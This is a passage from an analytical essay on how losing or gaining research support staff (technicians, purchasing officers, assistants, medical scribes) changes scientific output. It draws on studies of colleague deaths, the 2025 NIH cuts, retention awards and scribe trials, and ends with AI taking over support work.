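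An effect on papers is even harder to find because the study relates each year's papers to that year's minimum wage, although much of the work behind them was done earlier. Laboratories that relied heavily on undergraduates would be a better place to look, since they cut undergraduate days by about 17%, but the study estimates the effect on papers only for all laboratories together. It therefore provides good evidence about who takes over when assistants leave, but little about what assistants add to output.

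### When a helpful colleague dies

A death removes a colleague completely, and usually for reasons unrelated to the work of the people left behind. In *Reconceptualizing Stars*, Oettl (2012) studied 149 immunologists who died between 1978 and 2008, and matched each with a similar immunologist who was still alive. The study examined what happened to the papers that their coauthors wrote without them.

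Oettl measured how helpful the scientists had been by counting how often others thanked them in *The Journal of Immunology*. Scientists counted as helpful if they were ever in the top 20% for thanks in a single year, which took three mentions in 1995. They counted as highly productive if they had reached the top 5% for both citations and publications, with publications weighted by how often their journals are cited. Of the 149 scientists, 28 were only helpful, 17 only highly productive, 35 both and 69 neither.

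The table combines Oettl's estimates to show the total change in coauthors' output after the death of each kind of scientist. Changes of 4% or less could easily be due to chance.

| Scientist who died | Coauthors' papers | Papers weighted by journal | Citations to those papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither helpful nor highly productive | −12% | −4% | +4% |
| Highly productive only | −1% | +3% | +1% |
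| Helpful only | −17% | −18% | −25% |
| Both | −16% | −20% | −19% |

In Oettl's summary, the death of a helpful scientist reduced the quality of coauthors' output by 14% to 16% but not the quantity. This is true only in comparison with the first row, which covers coauthors of scientists who were neither helpful nor highly productive. Those coauthors also published about 12% fewer papers after the death, but in better journals on average, so their weighted total hardly fell. After a helpful colleague died, coauthors' number of papers and weighted total both fell by roughly a sixth to a fifth.

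The most surprising result is in the second row. When a highly productive but not especially helpful scientist died, coauthors lost nothing that Oettl could detect, and some may even have gained time for their own projects. A scientist's help can evidently matter more to colleagues than how much that scientist publishes.

But the 63 helpful scientists were researchers, not support staff. On average, they had been publishing for about 33 years and had written 58 papers. Their deaths took away ideas, contacts and perhaps access to a laboratory, as well as help. A university that lost a technician would lose different things.

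Oettl also used keywords in the acknowledgments to distinguish kinds of help. Losing a colleague known for advice and criticism reduced coauthors' weighted output by 15% more than losing one who wasn't. The difference was 14% for help with tests and tools, 10% for materials such as cells and antibodies, and 4% for technical assistance, though the last figure could be due to chance.

One explanation Oettl gives is that technical help is easier to replace. Many people can run a routine procedure, so the survivors soon find someone else, but few people can spot the flaw in an experiment before it starts. Materials fall in between, because losing them sets a laboratory back until it finds another supplier. Oettl also suggests that a death does less damage when the benefits of the help last. For example, a scientist who has learnt a technique from a colleague can still use it after the colleague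 dies.

If this second explanation holds, a study of lost support may greatly understate what a helper contributed, because it measures only what stops when the helper leaves. Samila, Oettl and Hasan (2021), in *Helpful Behavior and the Durability of Collaborative Ties*, found a lasting benefit of this kind among 11,084 pairs of immunologists, some of which had lost a third coauthor. Losing a coauthor who hadn't been helpful lowered a pair's chance of working together again by 5 to 12 percentage points, but pairs that lost a helpful one carried on. Samila and colleagues think that helpful people make their coauthors more helpful too. Similarly, a laboratory might lose a technician who had trained its students well without any drop in output.

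The ranking of advice above technical help fits the claim that judgement is scarce, but the ranking is uncertain. The estimate for technical help is compatible with anything from a 17% loss to a 10% gain, so the true loss could be as large as the loss from missing advice. The estimate is imprecise because the scientists who died had been thanked an average of 0.13 times for technical help, compared with 1.7 times for advice and criticism. Technicians and staff scientists also do a lot of testing, and help with tests and tools seemed to matter nearly as much as advice, although that estimate is uncertain too.

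In one acknowledgement that Oettl gives as typical, the author thanks two doctors for suggestions and encouragement, and "Mrs. Patricia Hubertus for technical assistance". We can use the study to help guess how much the author's work would have suffered from losing one of the doctors, but not from losing Hubertus, because everyone in the sample was a published immunologist with an obituary.

### The 2025 staff cuts at the National Institutes of Health

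Besides funding research at universities, NIH has its own laboratories and a research hospital. In 2025 the Trump administration cut many of the people who bought supplies and hired staff for these facilities. This could have been a good natural experiment, because most of the scientists stayed and the cuts had little to do with how good the support staff were. According to 27 UNIHTED's *The Bethesda Declaration*, a critical account by current and former NIH staff published in June 2026, the agency chose which jobs to cut by broad category and dismissed whole human resources branches in alphabetical order.

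Unfortunately, the agency also restricted spending at about the same time. In January 2025, before the mass dismissals, a government pause led NIH to stop most purchasing. Researchers with patients in the hospital told CNN that they couldn't order test tubes to draw blood, and one expected to run out of key supplies within days. The purchasing staff were still in their jobs, so this episode is not evidence of what they contribute. The same is true of the $1 limit that the administration placed on most government credit cards in February, which delayed orders at several agencies, as Undark's *Federal Science Hamstrung by DOGE’s Credit Card Spending Limit* (2025) describes.

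The NIH job cuts of early April went much further. Kaiser (2025), in *How Trump Upended Science*, reports that about 1,300 people lost their jobs and the cuts eliminated many of the offices for purchasing, human resources, policy and communications. The cards began working again on 11 April, although only for "mission-critical items", according to Splinter's *Vague, Tepid Signs of a Thaw at the National Institutes of Health*, so delays after that date are better evidence of the effect of losing staff.

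The delays did continue. In May, Kaiser quoted a postdoc who said that mice or a microscope part would take six months to arrive instead of the usual two weeks. The few senior scientists with agency credit cards had more requests than they could handle, and researchers shared antibodies to keep working. Splinter's *‘Taking the Side of Cancer’* reports that the National Cancer Institute, the largest part of NIH, told its staff that $4.4 million of purchases were waiting after many people in its acquisitions office had lost their jobs. Some of this backlog was probably left over from the freeze, since even a full office would need time to clear the queue from a month without orders.

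It is also hard to say exactly when the staff stopped working. 27 UNIHTED says that NIH asked purchasing staff to keep working after they received dismissal notices, and that most of them left on 14 July 2025. A year after the first cuts, NIH staff still complained of backlogs and of having no contracts to repair their instruments. But by then a new rule sent every order above $15,000 through a slow central process, which would cause delays even with plenty of staff.

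At one institute, the people who managed government property were gone, and the senior managers who took over didn't know how to use the electronic system. According to 27 UNIHTED, staff with broken laptops couldn't get new ones.

When universities lost undergraduate assistants, graduate students could do more of the work themselves. But most NIH scientists couldn't take over purchasing, because they had no authority to place orders. If no one can order mice, a laboratory can't run its mouse experiments, however many scientists it has, so the damage from losing a purchasing officer can be much larger than you'd expect from that person's salary.

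A six-month wait can set research back by less than six months, since a laboratory that can work on something else in the meantime may lose very little. If the wait stays at six months, scientists can also learn to order half a year ahead, so most of the loss happens once instead of every year. The wait most affects scientists who can't plan ahead, such as those whose microscope breaks or who need to run an unexpected experiment because of their last result. It therefore probably harms exploratory research more than routine research.

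### When the technicians go

The best NIH evidence about technicians comes from cancer treatment. A team at the NIH research hospital makes treatments from patients' own immune cells, and the cuts removed several of the skilled technicians who prepared them. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *NIH cuts mean delays for specialized cancer treatments*, the team could then make treatments for only one patient a week, down from two or three, and patients waited eight to ten weeks instead of two or three.

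Output therefore fell by a half to two-thirds, far more than any of the comparisons between laboratories would predict. Training a new technician for this work takes four to six months, so even if replacements had started the next day, the team would have made roughly 17 to 52 fewer treatments by the time they were trained. Replacements couldn't start that soon, because federal contracting is slow and many of the former staff were already interviewing for other jobs.

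This figure may not apply to technicians in general, for two reasons. First, making a treatment is closer to manufacturing than to discovery. If each treatment takes a fixed number of skilled hours, losing half the available hours halves the output, whereas a laboratory writing papers can change its plans. Second, the loss of technicians may not explain the whole fall. Steven Rosenberg, a pioneer of these treatments, told Kaiser that staff cuts and slow purchasing were both delaying his patients' treatment.

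Figures for the whole hospital are harder to interpret. It had fewer than 70 patients in April 2025, compared with more than 100 in April of past years. The hospital had lost technicians and administrators, but at least 25 of its roughly 320 physician-researchers were also leaving, according to Kaiser, and patients from abroad were finding it harder to come.

NIH's own decisions may be better evidence. In February 2025 it dismissed nearly 1,200 people who were new to the agency or had recently changed jobs. It quickly rehired the clinical staff and animal care workers among them because it had become clear that they were essential. Animals need food every day, so people notice at once when the person who feeds them is gone, but they might take a year to notice the absence of someone who maintains instruments or checks data.

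The later departures are worse evidence, because many people chose to leave. 27 UNIHTED puts the total loss between January 2025 and April 2026 at more than 4,400 staff, a fifth to a quarter of the workforce. KFF Health News' *The NIH Workforce Is Its Smallest in Decades* reports that NIH had about 17,100 employees by 2026, the fewest in at least two decades. Federal data cited by POZ show that about four in five of those who left had retired, quit, moved to another job or reached the end of an appointment. Some scientists said they left partly because they couldn't get equipment and supplies. If the most able people found new jobs most easily, a later fall in output would reflect the loss of talent as well as support.

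One of those who left was Daniel Dulebohn, who had spent nearly two decades at NIH's Rocky Mountain Laboratories in Montana. Dulebohn ran equipment for biochemical analysis that few others know how to use, and other scientists came for help when they couldn't work out whether a molecule would block an infection, according to KFF Health News. This kind of loss is likely to last, because the person who could have taught the skill is gone too. But nobody has measured how those scientists' work has gone since.

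As of late 2026, the evidence from NIH covers delays, patients and staff numbers rather than papers. A count of papers would still be hard to interpret, since many papers published in 2026 report work from before the cuts. There is also no obvious comparison group, because university laboratories had problems too. In a national survey of federally funded researchers, summarised by the Partnership to End Addiction, more than a quarter had laid off laboratory members and more than two in five had cancelled planned research.

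### Fewer papers from the Environmental Protection Agency

The nonprofit Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility found that scientists at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published 275 peer-reviewed studies in 2025, 19% fewer than in 2024. When the group counted again in 2026, they had published 61 that year. The group expects 163 for the whole year, about half the number for 2024. The headline of Chemistry World's *Trump administration job cuts have led to peer-reviewed publications falling dramatically* (2026) attributes the fall to staff cuts.

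The cuts probably contributed, but not mainly through lost support. Most of the papers missing in 2025 would have reported work from before the cuts, and losing a technician in April 2025 can't have spoiled an experiment from 2023. More likely, scientists left with papers half written, or the agency held papers back. Scientists in at least one research office had instructions to pause their efforts to publish.

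The agency also lost scientists, so the total number of papers is a poor measure of how productive the remaining ones are. If 19% of the scientists left and the rest published as much as before, the number of papers would fall by 19% without anyone becoming less productive. To estimate the effect of losing support staff, we would need the number of papers per remaining scientist, ideally compared between offices that lost many technicians and offices that lost few. We would also need the trend before 2024, since output may already have been falling. The projection for 2026 assumes that papers will keep appearing at the same rate for the rest of the year.

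### When the grant is late

Universities lose support in a less dramatic way whenever a grant runs out before the next one starts. *Science, Interrupted* (Tham, 2020) studied laboratories that depend on the R01, NIH's standard grant for an independent scientist, which usually lasts four or five years. Sometimes NIH renews a grant but the new money arrives late, perhaps because Congress hasn't agreed a budget. Tham compared laboratories that waited more than 30 days with those whose money arrived on time. NIH eventually renewed every grant in the study within the same financial year.

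The gaps had a large effect on laboratories with only one such grant. Over the two years around the end of the old grant, they spent on average 26% less NIH money a month than laboratories without a gap, and 94% less at the lowest point. They started cutting before the old grant ended, because they didn't know whether the next one would come, and took about nine months after it ended to catch up. The total shortfall equaled about six months of normal spending, and most of it was money for people.

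Laboratories with several grants hardly changed their total spending during a funding gap. Their scientists could move people to another grant until the money arrived. Tham also followed individual employees and found that those connected to several grants were less likely to leave the payroll. In some occupations, the gap didn't affect them at all. Whether a technician stays through a gap therefore depends a good deal on how many grants the scientist has, which has little to do with how useful the technician is.

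The accounts can't show how many people left, because they cover federal and other outside grants but not the university's own money. A department might pay a technician's salary for three months, and a graduate student might teach for a term, while both keep working in the laboratory. So a 94% fall in NIH spending doesn't mean the laboratory was nearly empty.

The recovery in spending also doesn't show that the same people came back. A laboratory that loses a technician with ten years' experience and hires a beginner may soon have about the same wage bill as before. If only that technician knew how to keep an unreliable instrument running, the laboratory is worse off in a way that its accounts don't record. Supporters of permanent posts worry about this risk, and Tham's results make it plausible for laboratories with one grant.

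Tham's estimates of the effect on papers are too imprecise to show whether the gaps did any harm, which isn't surprising because the effect would probably be small. Six months of NIH money is about $180,000 for the average laboratory in Sattari and colleagues' payroll records. By their estimate, losing that much would mean one or two fewer papers in total, spread over several years, at a laboratory that publishes about 27 a year. The loss might be smaller if the laboratory spent the money later, or larger if the gap broke up an experienced team.

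The gaps weren't random, since NIH may hurry to renew the projects it likes best. Publication records ease this concern somewhat, because the affected scientists weren't becoming less productive before the gap. But a funding gap takes away technicians, students, postdocs and supplies all at once, so even a precise estimate of its effect on papers wouldn't isolate the effect of losing support staff.

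### How large would a serious loss be?

Losses of laboratory equipment and materials have more clearly reduced scientists' output. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, studied about a hundred fires, floods and similar disasters that destroyed laboratory equipment and materials in Europe and North America without killing or injuring anyone. They compared the heads of the damaged laboratories with similar scientists elsewhere, 488 people in all. After a disaster, laboratory heads published 16% fewer papers on average, and their output showed no sign of recovery 20 years later. The number of papers in the top 5% for quality fell about twice as much as the number in the bottom half.

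The effect depended on what the laboratory had lost. Scientists who lost only things they could buy again, such as standard microscopes, recovered within about two years, if they suffered at all. The lasting damage came from losing things they had made themselves, such as special instruments, collections of specimens and genetically altered animals. In 2002 a fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, destroyed genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop. One of the scientists said replacing them could take as long.

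The same distinction may apply to people. A laboratory can hire someone else to prepare standard solutions, but it can't hire someone who already knows an instrument that exists nowhere else. If so, losing an ordinary assistant should set a laboratory back a few weeks or months, while losing a specialist could reduce its output for years. Technicians also look after many of the things that Baruffaldi and Gaessler found hard to replace, so a laboratory may also lose its mice when the person who breeds them leaves.

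Scientists in older laboratories recovered from disasters, often by changing what they worked on, probably because much of what they had lost was already out of date. A laboratory built around an ageing technique and the technician who runs it might also do better in the long run if it lost the technician and had to change. This is only an analogy, since the study is about equipment and excluded disasters that harmed people.

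The deaths of star scientists offer a second comparison. Oettl cites a study by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang in which the coauthors of eminent life scientists produced 5% to 10% less after the scientist died. Among the immunologists, coauthors' weighted output fell by 12% after the death of a highly productive colleague. Baruffaldi and Gaessler describe work by Waldinger on German and Austrian universities, whose output recovered after Allied bombing destroyed their facilities but not after they lost scientists.

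Under the multiplicative formula with an exponent of 0.2 for support, a laboratory that permanently loses one of its two technicians produces 13% less. That is nearly as much as scientists lost when a disaster destroyed their equipment, and more than the coauthors of most stars lost. It seems high for a technician whose routine work others can take over, but quite possible for one with rare skills.

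Researchers should also be able to detect a loss of that size. Baruffaldi and Gaessler found a fall of 16% with 244 affected laboratory heads. The minimum-wage study had more than 11,000 laboratories but could show little about output, because each one lost so little help. A study of a few hundred laboratories that each lost a technician for reasons unrelated to their research would be much more informative, if it followed them long enough for the papers to appear.

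## What happens when scientists gain support

Some American medical schools have given scientists money to hire help. The best-documented recent programme is at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where many early-career scientists with young children or ailing relatives fell behind on their research during the COVID-19 pandemic. The university gave them awards of $10,000 to $50,000 to speed up projects that already had funding (Gibson, Duffort and colleagues, 2025, *Providing resource to hire “extra hands” as a strategy*). They could spend the money on people such as study coordinators, statisticians, graduate students and scientific editors, but not on their own salaries.

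The university made 28 awards totalling $1,005,266. By April 2025, two to three years after the awards began, 26 recipients (93%) were still in academia. They credited more than 200 manuscripts to the money and had won 15 new NIH grants. They also reported better wellbeing and less strain from caring for their families, although Gibson and colleagues note that schools and care centres had reopened in the meantime.

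Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell how much of this the awards caused. Only 32 people applied, and Gibson and colleagues chose not to survey the four who did not receive awards, because those four had already said they were struggling to balance work and family.

The retention figure seems less impressive after a rough comparison with usual attrition among academic physicians. Gibson and colleagues cite data showing that over 40% of physicians leave academia within ten years of becoming assistant professors at academic medical centres. At a steady rate, about 13% would leave in two and three-quarter years, or roughly four people out of 28. The programme lost two, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The recipients also had research grants already, so they were probably less likely than most to leave.

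The number of manuscripts is too high to be the effect of the awards. The programme spent about $5,000 per manuscript. At Sattari and colleagues' estimate of 0.8 extra papers per $100,000, the whole programme would have produced about eight papers. The awards may have been better value than ordinary grants, because they went to projects that already had funding and perhaps unpublished data, but they are unlikely to have been 25 times better. Recipients probably credited the awards with many papers that they would have finished anyway, perhaps a little later.

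The interviews are better evidence of how the help worked. Recipients said it let them delegate research tasks and concentrate on writing papers and grant proposals. But they also had to attend a monthly career seminar, and many valued the company of others in the same position, so some of the benefit may have come from that.

### Money is not only help

The Alabama awards grew out of the Doris Duke Fund to Retain Clinical Scientists, which began in 2015. *Doris Duke Charitable Foundation Fund to Retain Clinical Scientists* (Jagsi, Beeland and colleagues, 2022) reports that the fund supported about 147 researchers at ten institutions before the pandemic. In 2021 the foundation and its partners gave another $12.1 million to 22 institutions.

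*Insights from an Intervention to Support Early Career Faculty* (Szczygiel, Jones and colleagues, 2021) reports that individual awards in the original programme were about $30,000 to $40,000. One of the 12 programme directors interviewed for the paper said that a scientist could use the money to pay for part of a research assistant's time and keep their own time for "high-level stuff". The Walder Foundation's *Empowering Clinical Researchers Post-COVID* describes Patel, an intensive-care doctor with a baby at home who fell behind on research while treating COVID patients. Patel hired a research assistant, who was "absolutely keeping the research mission afloat".

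Other recipients may have used the money differently, since the fund's rules also allow them to pay for executive coaching or buy themselves out of clinical work. A doctor who gives up a day of clinic each week gains a day for research without hiring anyone. Even a perfect estimate of the fund's effect would therefore combine the value of support staff with the value of having more time.

Sometimes the money is used to keep existing staff rather than add new ones. The University of Wisconsin–Madison gives up to $30,000 to faculty whose research has suffered from a crisis such as serious family illness. *Evaluation of the Vilas Life Cycle Professorship Program* (Pribbenow and Sheridan, 2015) quotes one recipient who would otherwise have had to lay off essential staff and leave key experiments unfinished. In that case the award prevented a loss of support, which may be worth more than an extra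 assistant in a laboratory that is running normally. Six of the eight recipients in 2013/14 had been at risk of leaving the university, and all six said the grant was why they stayed. They may be right, but people who have just received help in a crisis are likely to judge its effects generously.

Few evaluations measure research output. *A Process Evaluation of a Program to Retain Clinical Scientists* (2025) reports that scholars in a similar programme at Mount Sinai in New York found regular meetings with the programme's directors most useful, with 83% of respondents choosing them.

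### Why a twentyfold return is not an effect

Supporters of these programmes often compare their cost with the grants that recipients later win. One example is the Claflin Distinguished Scholar Awards, which Massachusetts General Hospital created in 1997 for women in junior faculty posts who were raising children, and which paid each recipient $30,000 a year for two years. Jagsi, Butterton and colleagues (2007), in *A Targeted Intervention for the Career Development of Women in Academic Medicine*, report that the hospital spent $2.1 million on the 35 awards it made up to 2004. The 32 recipients still at the hospital in 2005 had since won $51.4 million in research grants, over 24 times the cost of the awards.

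UMass Chan Medical School reports something similar. It gave up to $30,000 each to 22 junior faculty with heavy family responsibilities, who went on to win more than $15 million. The school's page *Faculty Scholar Award* calls this "a 23-fold return on investment". Such claims can influence funders. The Doris Duke Charitable Foundation mentions an earlier programme's "return on investment" when explaining why it set up its own fund.

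The ratios are high mainly because the awards are small compared with ordinary research grants. The Claflin recipients won about $1.6 million each, which is what an average laboratory in Sattari and colleagues' records gets from NIH in four or five years. Any programme that gives $60,000 to a scientist who then has a normal career can report a ratio above twenty, even if the money made no difference.

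The programmes also choose people who are likely to win grants. Massachusetts General asked applicants for a research proposal and letters of support, and funded about a third of them. UMass Chan explicitly considered applicants' potential to win outside funding. Suppose a committee picks a scientist who would have won $1.5 million anyway, and a $60,000 award raises this to $1.6 million. The reported ratio would be about 27, but the extra grant money would be only 1.7 times the cost of the award.

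Even that extra money isn't clearly a gain for science, because when a hospital's scientist wins an NIH grant, another scientist usually misses out. The hospital benefits, but research as a whole benefits only if the hospital's scientist uses the money better than the other would have. A grant is an input to research, so a funder should care more about what scientists discover with it than about the grant itself.

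### Recipients and rejected applicants

Comparing recipients with applicants who missed out removes some of these problems, because both groups wanted the help. Jagsi, Butterton and colleagues report that 22 of the 40 Claflin award recipients had been promoted by July 2006, compared with 25 of the 81 applicants who never won. Recipients were also more likely to have stayed at the hospital, but that gap depends heavily on when people applied. The table groups applicants by the year they won or, if they never did, the year they last applied.

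| Year | Recipients still at the hospital | Others still at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2000 | 11 of 12 | 17 of 37 |
| 2001–2005 | 25 of 28 | 38 of 44 |
| All years | 36 of 40 (90%) | 55 of 81 (68%) |

The overall gap of 22 percentage points is partly due to applicants who never won having had more time to leave. Almost half of them had applied by 2000, compared with less than a third of recipients. If each year's recipients had stayed at the same rate as that year's unsuccessful applicants, about 74% would have remained, which narrows the gap to 16 points.

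Repeat applications also bias the comparison in favour of recipients. Suppose two women apply unsuccessfully in 1997. One leaves, while the other stays, applies again and wins in 2000. The first counts as an unsuccessful applicant who left, and the second as a recipient who stayed, even if the award affected neither decision. This could explain part of the large gap among early applicants. A real benefit could also take several years to appear, since people tend to leave when a grant runs out or they fail to get promoted.

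Jagsi, Butterton and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on the comparison. They believe the recipients already had stronger records when they applied, and the study had too few applicants to adjust for this.

A Harvard programme allows a similar comparison, although it offered research training rather than hired help. *Impact of the KL2/Catalyst Medical Research Investigator Training (CMeRIT) Program* reports that 47 of 50 women who won an award stayed in clinical and translational research (research on patients, or on turning discoveries into treatments), compared with 129 of 184 women who applied unsuccessfully. No other outcome differed significantly between these two groups. Ten recipients from underrepresented groups published about 2.0 papers a year, while 47 unsuccessful applicants from those groups published 2.9, a difference that could be due to chance.

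Recipients in both programmes were more likely to stay. If the awards caused even part of this, retention could be their main benefit, because a scientist who gives up research publishes nothing more. Suppose an award of $36,000, the Alabama average, keeps one in ten recipients from leaving. The programme then pays $360,000 for each scientist it retains, which could be good value for someone with decades of research ahead. But better retention would be little evidence of how much an assistant adds to the output of a scientist who would have stayed anyway.

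### When doctors get scribes

Researchers have run randomised trials of medical scribes, whose job is close to research support. A scribe accompanies a doctor, writes up consultations, finds old records, arranges tests and books beds. The doctor still examines the patient and decides on treatment.

In *Impact of scribes on emergency medicine doctors’ productivity and patient throughput*, Walker, Ben-Meir and colleagues (2019) trained 12 scribes and randomly assigned them to the shifts of 88 experienced doctors in five Australian emergency departments. The same doctors worked some shifts with a scribe and some without, which largely rules out the possibility that better doctors got more help.

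Doctors saw 1.31 patients an hour with a scribe and 1.13 without, an increase of 16%. Patients typically spent 19 minutes less in the department. The benefit depended on where the doctor worked.

| Doctor's role | Patients an hour without a scribe | Patients an hour with a scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Senior doctor assessing new arrivals | 2.27 | 2.80 |
| Children's emergencies | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Serious emergencies | 1.04 | 1.12 |
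| Less urgent cases | 1.23 | 1.18 (no clear change) |

Scribes helped most where doctors saw many patients briefly, perhaps because each new patient brings another set of notes and orders. The result for less urgent cases is harder to explain.

The trial may overstate the usual benefit of scribes, since the doctors were volunteers who knew its purpose and could choose which patients to see. But most had little experience working with scribes and might have gained more with practice. Walker and colleagues didn't record unpaid overtime either. If doctors without scribes stayed late to finish their notes, the scribes saved more time than the trial measured.

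A larger American trial had mixed results. In 2018 Congress told the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, to test scribes for two years. The department randomly chose 12 medical centres to receive scribes in emergency departments or in specialist clinics with long waits. *Effect of a National VHA Medical Scribe Pilot on Provider Productivity* (Palani, Saeed and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the specialist clinics and found that doctors saw more patients, with no fall in patient satisfaction. *Costs and Productivity Benefits of the Department of Veterans Affairs* (Shafer, Palani and colleagues) reports that productivity rose by about 30% in cardiology and 20% in orthopaedics.

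Output fell in the emergency departments. A separate evaluation, *Effect of the Maintaining Internal Systems and Strengthening Integrated Outside Networks (MISSION)* (2024), compared six departments that received scribes with six that didn't. In the departments with scribes, each doctor saw about half a patient fewer per day, and patients stayed 29 minutes longer.

Working with scribes may have slowed the doctors down, but the scribes alone seem unlikely to have caused such large delays, because only two volunteers in each department had scribes and the trial measured productivity across whole departments. The trial also ran from mid-2020 to mid-2022. With just six departments in each group, differences in how the pandemic affected them could have distorted the results. The Australian trial avoided this problem by comparing shifts in the same departments.

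### What scribes cost compared with doctors

These trials also provide some of the best evidence on whether support is cheaper than hiring another professional. Shafer and colleagues estimate that a full-time scribe cost the VA $62,900 a year when it hired directly, or $74,600 through a contractor. Hiring enough doctors to get the same gains in cardiology and orthopaedics would have cost 75% more.

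In Australia, scribes cost slightly more than the doctors' time they saved. Walker and colleagues estimated that a doctor cost $165 an hour, so a 15% gain was worth $24.75. A scribe cost about $25.50 an hour, including $5 for training. The hospital had a net saving of about $26 an hour only because patients left sooner and freed up beds. Walker and colleagues left junior doctors out of the trial because their pay was so close to scribes' pay that the help was unlikely to be worth the cost.

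This makes the result hard to apply to laboratories, where the pay gap is much smaller. Suppose one assistant works full-time for one professional, and output rises in proportion to the number of professionals. To be worth hiring instead of more professionals, the assistant has to raise the professional's output by at least the assistant's wage as a share of the professional's. That share was about 15% in Australia. For a technician on half a scientist's salary, it would be 50%.

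A technician doesn't have to raise output by as much if adding scientists' time has diminishing returns too. With the exponent of 0.6 used earlier, spending half a salary on more scientists' time raises output by 28% instead of 50%, so a technician who costs the same has to raise it by more than 28%. If four scientists share the technician, each pays an eighth of a salary, and the required gain falls to about 7%. A gain of 16% would then be well worth the money, but each of the four might not gain as much as a doctor who has a scribe all day.

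### From the clinic to the laboratory

The scribe trials show that freeing skilled people from paperwork can raise their output by enough to matter. They are also evidence against the reasonable suspicion that professionals would waste most of the time saved. This gives some support to the Federal Demonstration Partnership's survey, in which scientists' own estimates implied that help with paperwork would increase their active research time by about a fifth.

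But extra hours could have a much smaller effect in research than in a hospital. An emergency doctor who finishes early usually has another patient waiting, while a scientist may be short of ideas or equipment, and their next project may depend on what the last one found.

The effect of support staff on scientists' output could also be larger than the effect of scribes in the trials. Scribes take over clerical work but don't examine patients, whereas a technician can run experiments that the scientist could not. The trials provide no evidence about this kind of help, or about the value of keeping skills in a laboratory for decades, so they are a better guide to the effect of administrative assistants than of technicians.

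The measures of output also differ. One more patient treated is a clearer benefit than one more paper, if the care is equally good. None of the scribe trials can test whether support leads to more original work.

### Testing shared staff

Universities also employ research administrators, grant-writing teams, software engineers and the staff of core facilities, which provide equipment and expertise to many laboratories. Evaluating these services raises the same selection problem as evaluating the awards. Suppose a grant-writing office's clients win funding for 30% of their applications, while other scientists win it for 20%. The office's clients may have done better because organised scientists are more likely to ask for help early, or because the office prefers to work on promising proposals.

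Comparing scientists before and after they use a service isn't enough either, because laboratories often approach a software group just as a project starts to do well. The comparison should include similar laboratories that wanted the service at the same time but couldn't get it.

A waiting list could provide such a group. Suppose a software team receives 60 suitable requests in a year and has time for 20. It could choose the 20 by lottery, then compare them with the other 40 on how many projects finished, how long they took and how often other scientists reused the code. This would require almost nothing beyond record-keeping, because the team has to turn away 40 requests anyway.

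A university with a new core facility could open access to departments in random order over several years and compare those that have access with those still waiting. An evaluation of a grant-writing office should count the time scientists spend on proposals as well as the grants they win. If the office only helps its clients beat other applicants, it may be a good investment for the university but adds little to research overall, whereas saving each scientist forty hours of writing would benefit everyone.

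### A trial that would settle the matter

A trial of research support would need to give scientists far more help than the existing awards do. The average Alabama award would pay for about seven months of full-time help at the VA's price for a directly hired scribe. If an assistant raised output by 15% while employed, seven months of help would raise a scientist's output over five years by only 1.7%.

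To see how many scientists it would take to detect that, we can use a standard approximation. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect, each group needs about

n = 16 × (spread ÷ effect)²

where the spread is the standard deviation of output between people, and the effect is the difference the trial is looking for. Walker and colleagues expected a spread of 0.3 patients an hour and wanted to detect an increase of 0.12, which gives 100 shifts per group. That was the number they planned for at each hospital.

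Suppose that five-year paper counts have a standard deviation of 60% of the average, after adjusting for each scientist's earlier record. Detecting a 1.7% effect would then require nearly 20,000 scientists per group. Even if an existing programme chose its recipients by lottery, the results could show almost nothing about its effect on papers, although they might provide some evidence about retention. Detecting a 15% effect would require 256 scientists per group, which is feasible for a large funder.

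The trial could recruit lead scientists who have a funded project, want more help and pass a basic quality check, then randomly assign them to three groups. The first group would get a full-time technician for five years, the second a postdoc for five years, and the third neither. Postdocs would be a suitable comparison because a technician might cost about the same. Schaller's figure of $64,194 a year for a postdoc is close to what the VA paid for a scribe. Comparing the technician group with the third group would test whether support raises output, and comparing it with the postdoc group would test whether a technician does so more cheaply than another scientist.

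Sharing an administrative assistant between several scientists would better test the value of freed time. For scientists with children, a funder could also compare hired help with childcare. Postdocs can already use the Swiss National Science Foundation's *Flexibility Grant* for either.

Some scientists in the third group would find help elsewhere, and technicians might help colleagues in nearby laboratories. Both would make the groups more alike and hide part of the effect. This has already happened in the Doris Duke programme, where one director told Szczygiel and colleagues that their school had begun offering services to unsuccessful applicants. The trial should therefore record who works in every laboratory and, where laboratories share staff, assign the whole department to the same group.

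The trial should count papers published from the start of the third year to the end of the seventh, because extra funding takes two or three years to lead to publications. It should also measure citations and ask experts to judge each scientist's best work without knowing which group it came from. It should follow people who leave research and count their later output as zero, or a group could look more productive because its weaker members had quit. New grants are worth recording, mainly to see whether the third group catches up by hiring its own staff.

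Testing whether better scientists gain more would take a larger trial, with roughly 1,000 people in each group. Detecting a difference between the gains of the stronger and weaker halves requires about four times as many people as detecting an average gain of the same size. Several funders could each run the same trial and combine their results. They would need to compare gains in numbers of papers as well as in percentages.

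With 256 scientists per group, the technicians and postdocs would cost about $33 million a year, or more than $160 million over five years. The VA's whole scribe trial cost $4.6 million. But most of the money for technicians and postdocs would pay for research, and a funder that already supports thousands of them could assign some of those posts at random instead of creating new ones.

The funder would have some results before the seven years were up. Time diaries could show within six months whether scientists with technicians spent more hours on research, and laboratory records could show within two years whether they completed more experiments. If they had done neither, a later rise in papers would be unlikely, and the funder could stop the trial early.

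## When AI does the support work

AI has made one kind of research support much cheaper. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and later 75%, although human developers still review it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company had an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such tasks are much of what laboratories hire research assistants and junior research engineers to do.

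If a shortage of support work was holding research back, output should be rising fast now that AI does some of it. So far, programmers have produced far more code but only modestly more finished software. AI companies report anything from no speedup to a doubling of their pace.

### What faster coding can do for a project

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 30 spent on coding and 70 on everything else, such as planning, waiting for experiments and interpreting results. If coding becomes ten times faster, it takes 3 days and the whole project takes 73, so the project runs about 1.37 times as fast (100/73).

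More generally, let f be the share of the time that a task takes, and k the factor by which it speeds up. Then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

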